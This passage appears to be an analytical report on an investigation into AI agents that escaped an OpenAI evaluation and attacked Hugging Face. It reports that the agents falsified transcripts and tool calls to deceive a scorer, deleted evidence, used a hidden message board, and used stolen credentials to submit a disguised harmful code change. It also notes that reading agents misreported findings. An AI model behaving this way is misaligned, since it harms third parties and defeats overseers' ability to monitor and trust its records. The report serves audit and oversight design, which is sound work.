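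The investigators looked for subtler or larger falsifications, but all the ones they found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the message board. The investigators acknowledge that successful concealment might be invisible, but argue that if agents had progressed that far, they would expect to see cases of intermediate severity. This argument is reasonable but weaker than a comparison with a log the agents couldn't affect.

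Writing false new entries is easier than changing old ones. Some agents wanted to remove evidence that they had already seen a stolen answer, and a few edited or deleted files in their own workspace. Their reasoning shows they recognised that these files weren't the record that mattered. The investigators found no case of an agent successfully rewriting the actual transcript by 13 July.

At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some tampering with the scorer. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not a human reader.

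The agents didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning traces, though the investigators couldn't establish why. The traces therefore provided some of the strongest evidence of misconduct. Agents wrote openly about fabricating records, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

The traces also changed the account of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the traces and messages that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The actions alone could support either explanation, so a company that keeps no reasoning traces has less evidence of why its agents acted.

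### How far AI models could be trusted to read the record

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or around 750,000 words. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Safety filters also obstructed their work until OpenAI gave them access without the filters.

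The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The first reading agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

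GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, so the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. They checked samples by hand, though even these were hard to interpret without a lot of context. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let its transcripts leave its systems or allow a rival's model onto them.

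The investigators think that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Their counts of messages and transcripts are therefore more reliable than their descriptions of what large groups of agents were trying to do.

### Who set the terms

Critics can point out that OpenAI, the company under investigation, controlled most of the conditions. It set the dates, supplied the records and the model used to read them, and could redact non-public information. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident, its safeguards or its planned changes.

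The published report also contains less evidence than the private one. The investigators gave OpenAI more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI's own report has almost no verbatim reasoning. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* quotes an advocate of regulation who argues that the report is evidence against letting companies monitor themselves.

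OpenAI explained the dates by telling the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store where the agents left their messages, on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. It also attested that the transcripts were unredacted. It had hired outside security advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of the agents' actions.

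The investigators say that they took no payment apart from the credits, and that OpenAI invited them back twice to improve the data. In their redaction statement, they say that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

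The redaction statement is useful because the investigators had seen the removed material and could have objected. The limits on scope are a bigger problem than the redactions, because the investigators had no mandate to judge how OpenAI handled the first signs of trouble, which its own account dates to May. Readers therefore have to rely mostly on what OpenAI says about whether it could have prevented the attack.

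### Warnings that OpenAI already had

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, models in testing had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI blocked this access but agents found other ways out during May and June.

Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June. OpenAI traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board but didn't stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

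In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which deleted the agents' messages. The people in charge of the repair didn't know that the agents had been using Artifactory to communicate. Deleting the messages removed a warning and, unless OpenAI had a backup, destroyed evidence. The message board then re-emerged, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

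OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. These signals were already in its records, so the main failure before the attack was that nobody connected them and stopped the test.

### The principles applied to the attack

An audit principle could have helped people prevent the attack or establish afterwards what had happened. The answers in the table are inferences from the published accounts, not findings by OpenAI, Hugging Face or the investigators.

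| Principle | Would it have prevented the attack? | Would it have improved the investigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Better coverage | Probably not | Yes |
| Independent capture | No | Yes |
| Tamper evidence | No | Only in part |
| Separated rights | Possibly | Yes |
| Prompt and wider read access | Probably, if the reader could stop the test | Yes |
| Confidentiality | No | It protected data but hid some evidence |

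Better log coverage would have preserved the deleted messages and filled the gaps in the transcripts. It probably wouldn't have stopped the agents, because OpenAI didn't act effectively on the warnings it had.

If a separate system, such as a gateway on a machine the agents couldn't reach, had also recorded each tool call, the investigators could have looked for mismatches between the two records instead of asking a model to spot suspicious passages. They did compare the transcripts with the message board, but the agents could write to both. Hugging Face's logs provided a better check on at least one point. Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts show the same date.

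A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, which were already false when the software recorded them. It could have helped investigators check whether the message board had been altered. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions on the machines that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI made the investigators' copy of the board on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but they couldn't rule it out. If a witness had held an earlier fingerprint of the board, the investigators could have used it to check the older messages. But OpenAI would have had no reason to fingerprint what it regarded as a temporary store of software packages.

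Those administrator permissions also failed the basic test for separated rights, because the agents could potentially change evidence about themselves. But removing them would not have prevented the message board, since agents could post with the ordinary access they needed to install software. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to isolate each agent's activity in the store from the others', and no improvement to the audit trail would replace that isolation.

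Reading the records promptly might have made the most difference. A person or monitor who saw the agents' messages on 8 July, understood them and had the authority to halt the evaluation could have done so three days before the agents gained deep access to Hugging Face's systems. Outside readers would probably have been too late, since the investigators needed three visits to understand the main events.

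Confidentiality rules had no obvious influence on the attack, but they limited what the public could learn about it. Hugging Face had good reason to keep credentials private. OpenAI's limit of 30 excerpts is harder to assess, because outsiders can't tell which of the withheld passages would have revealed how it trains its models. An arbitrator of the kind described earlier could have read those passages and decided.

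### What OpenAI has changed

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI sets out a plan that includes tighter network and access controls, regular automated security tests, better alerts and a central incident response process. The company is also extending the monitoring of reasoning traces and connecting that monitoring to tools that can contain an agent quickly.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in place by the time of the report would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider had the job of checking this estimate, but it is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating. The June alert also worked but didn't stop the test, so much depends on whether the person who receives the next alert can halt an evaluation without lengthy discussion.

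OpenAI also ran the test without the automatic review and blocking that it uses in its commercial products, so it was watching its own most capable agents less closely than its customers' agents. OpenAI concludes that those safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

Monitoring reasoning traces could make later investigations harder. The agents in July experimented with falsifying tool calls but did not alter their reasoning traces. If future models learn that someone acts on what they write in their traces, they may write less candidly, and auditors would depend more on records of tool calls. OpenAI could prepare by recording the exact time of every call and logging the calls somewhere the agents can't alter them.
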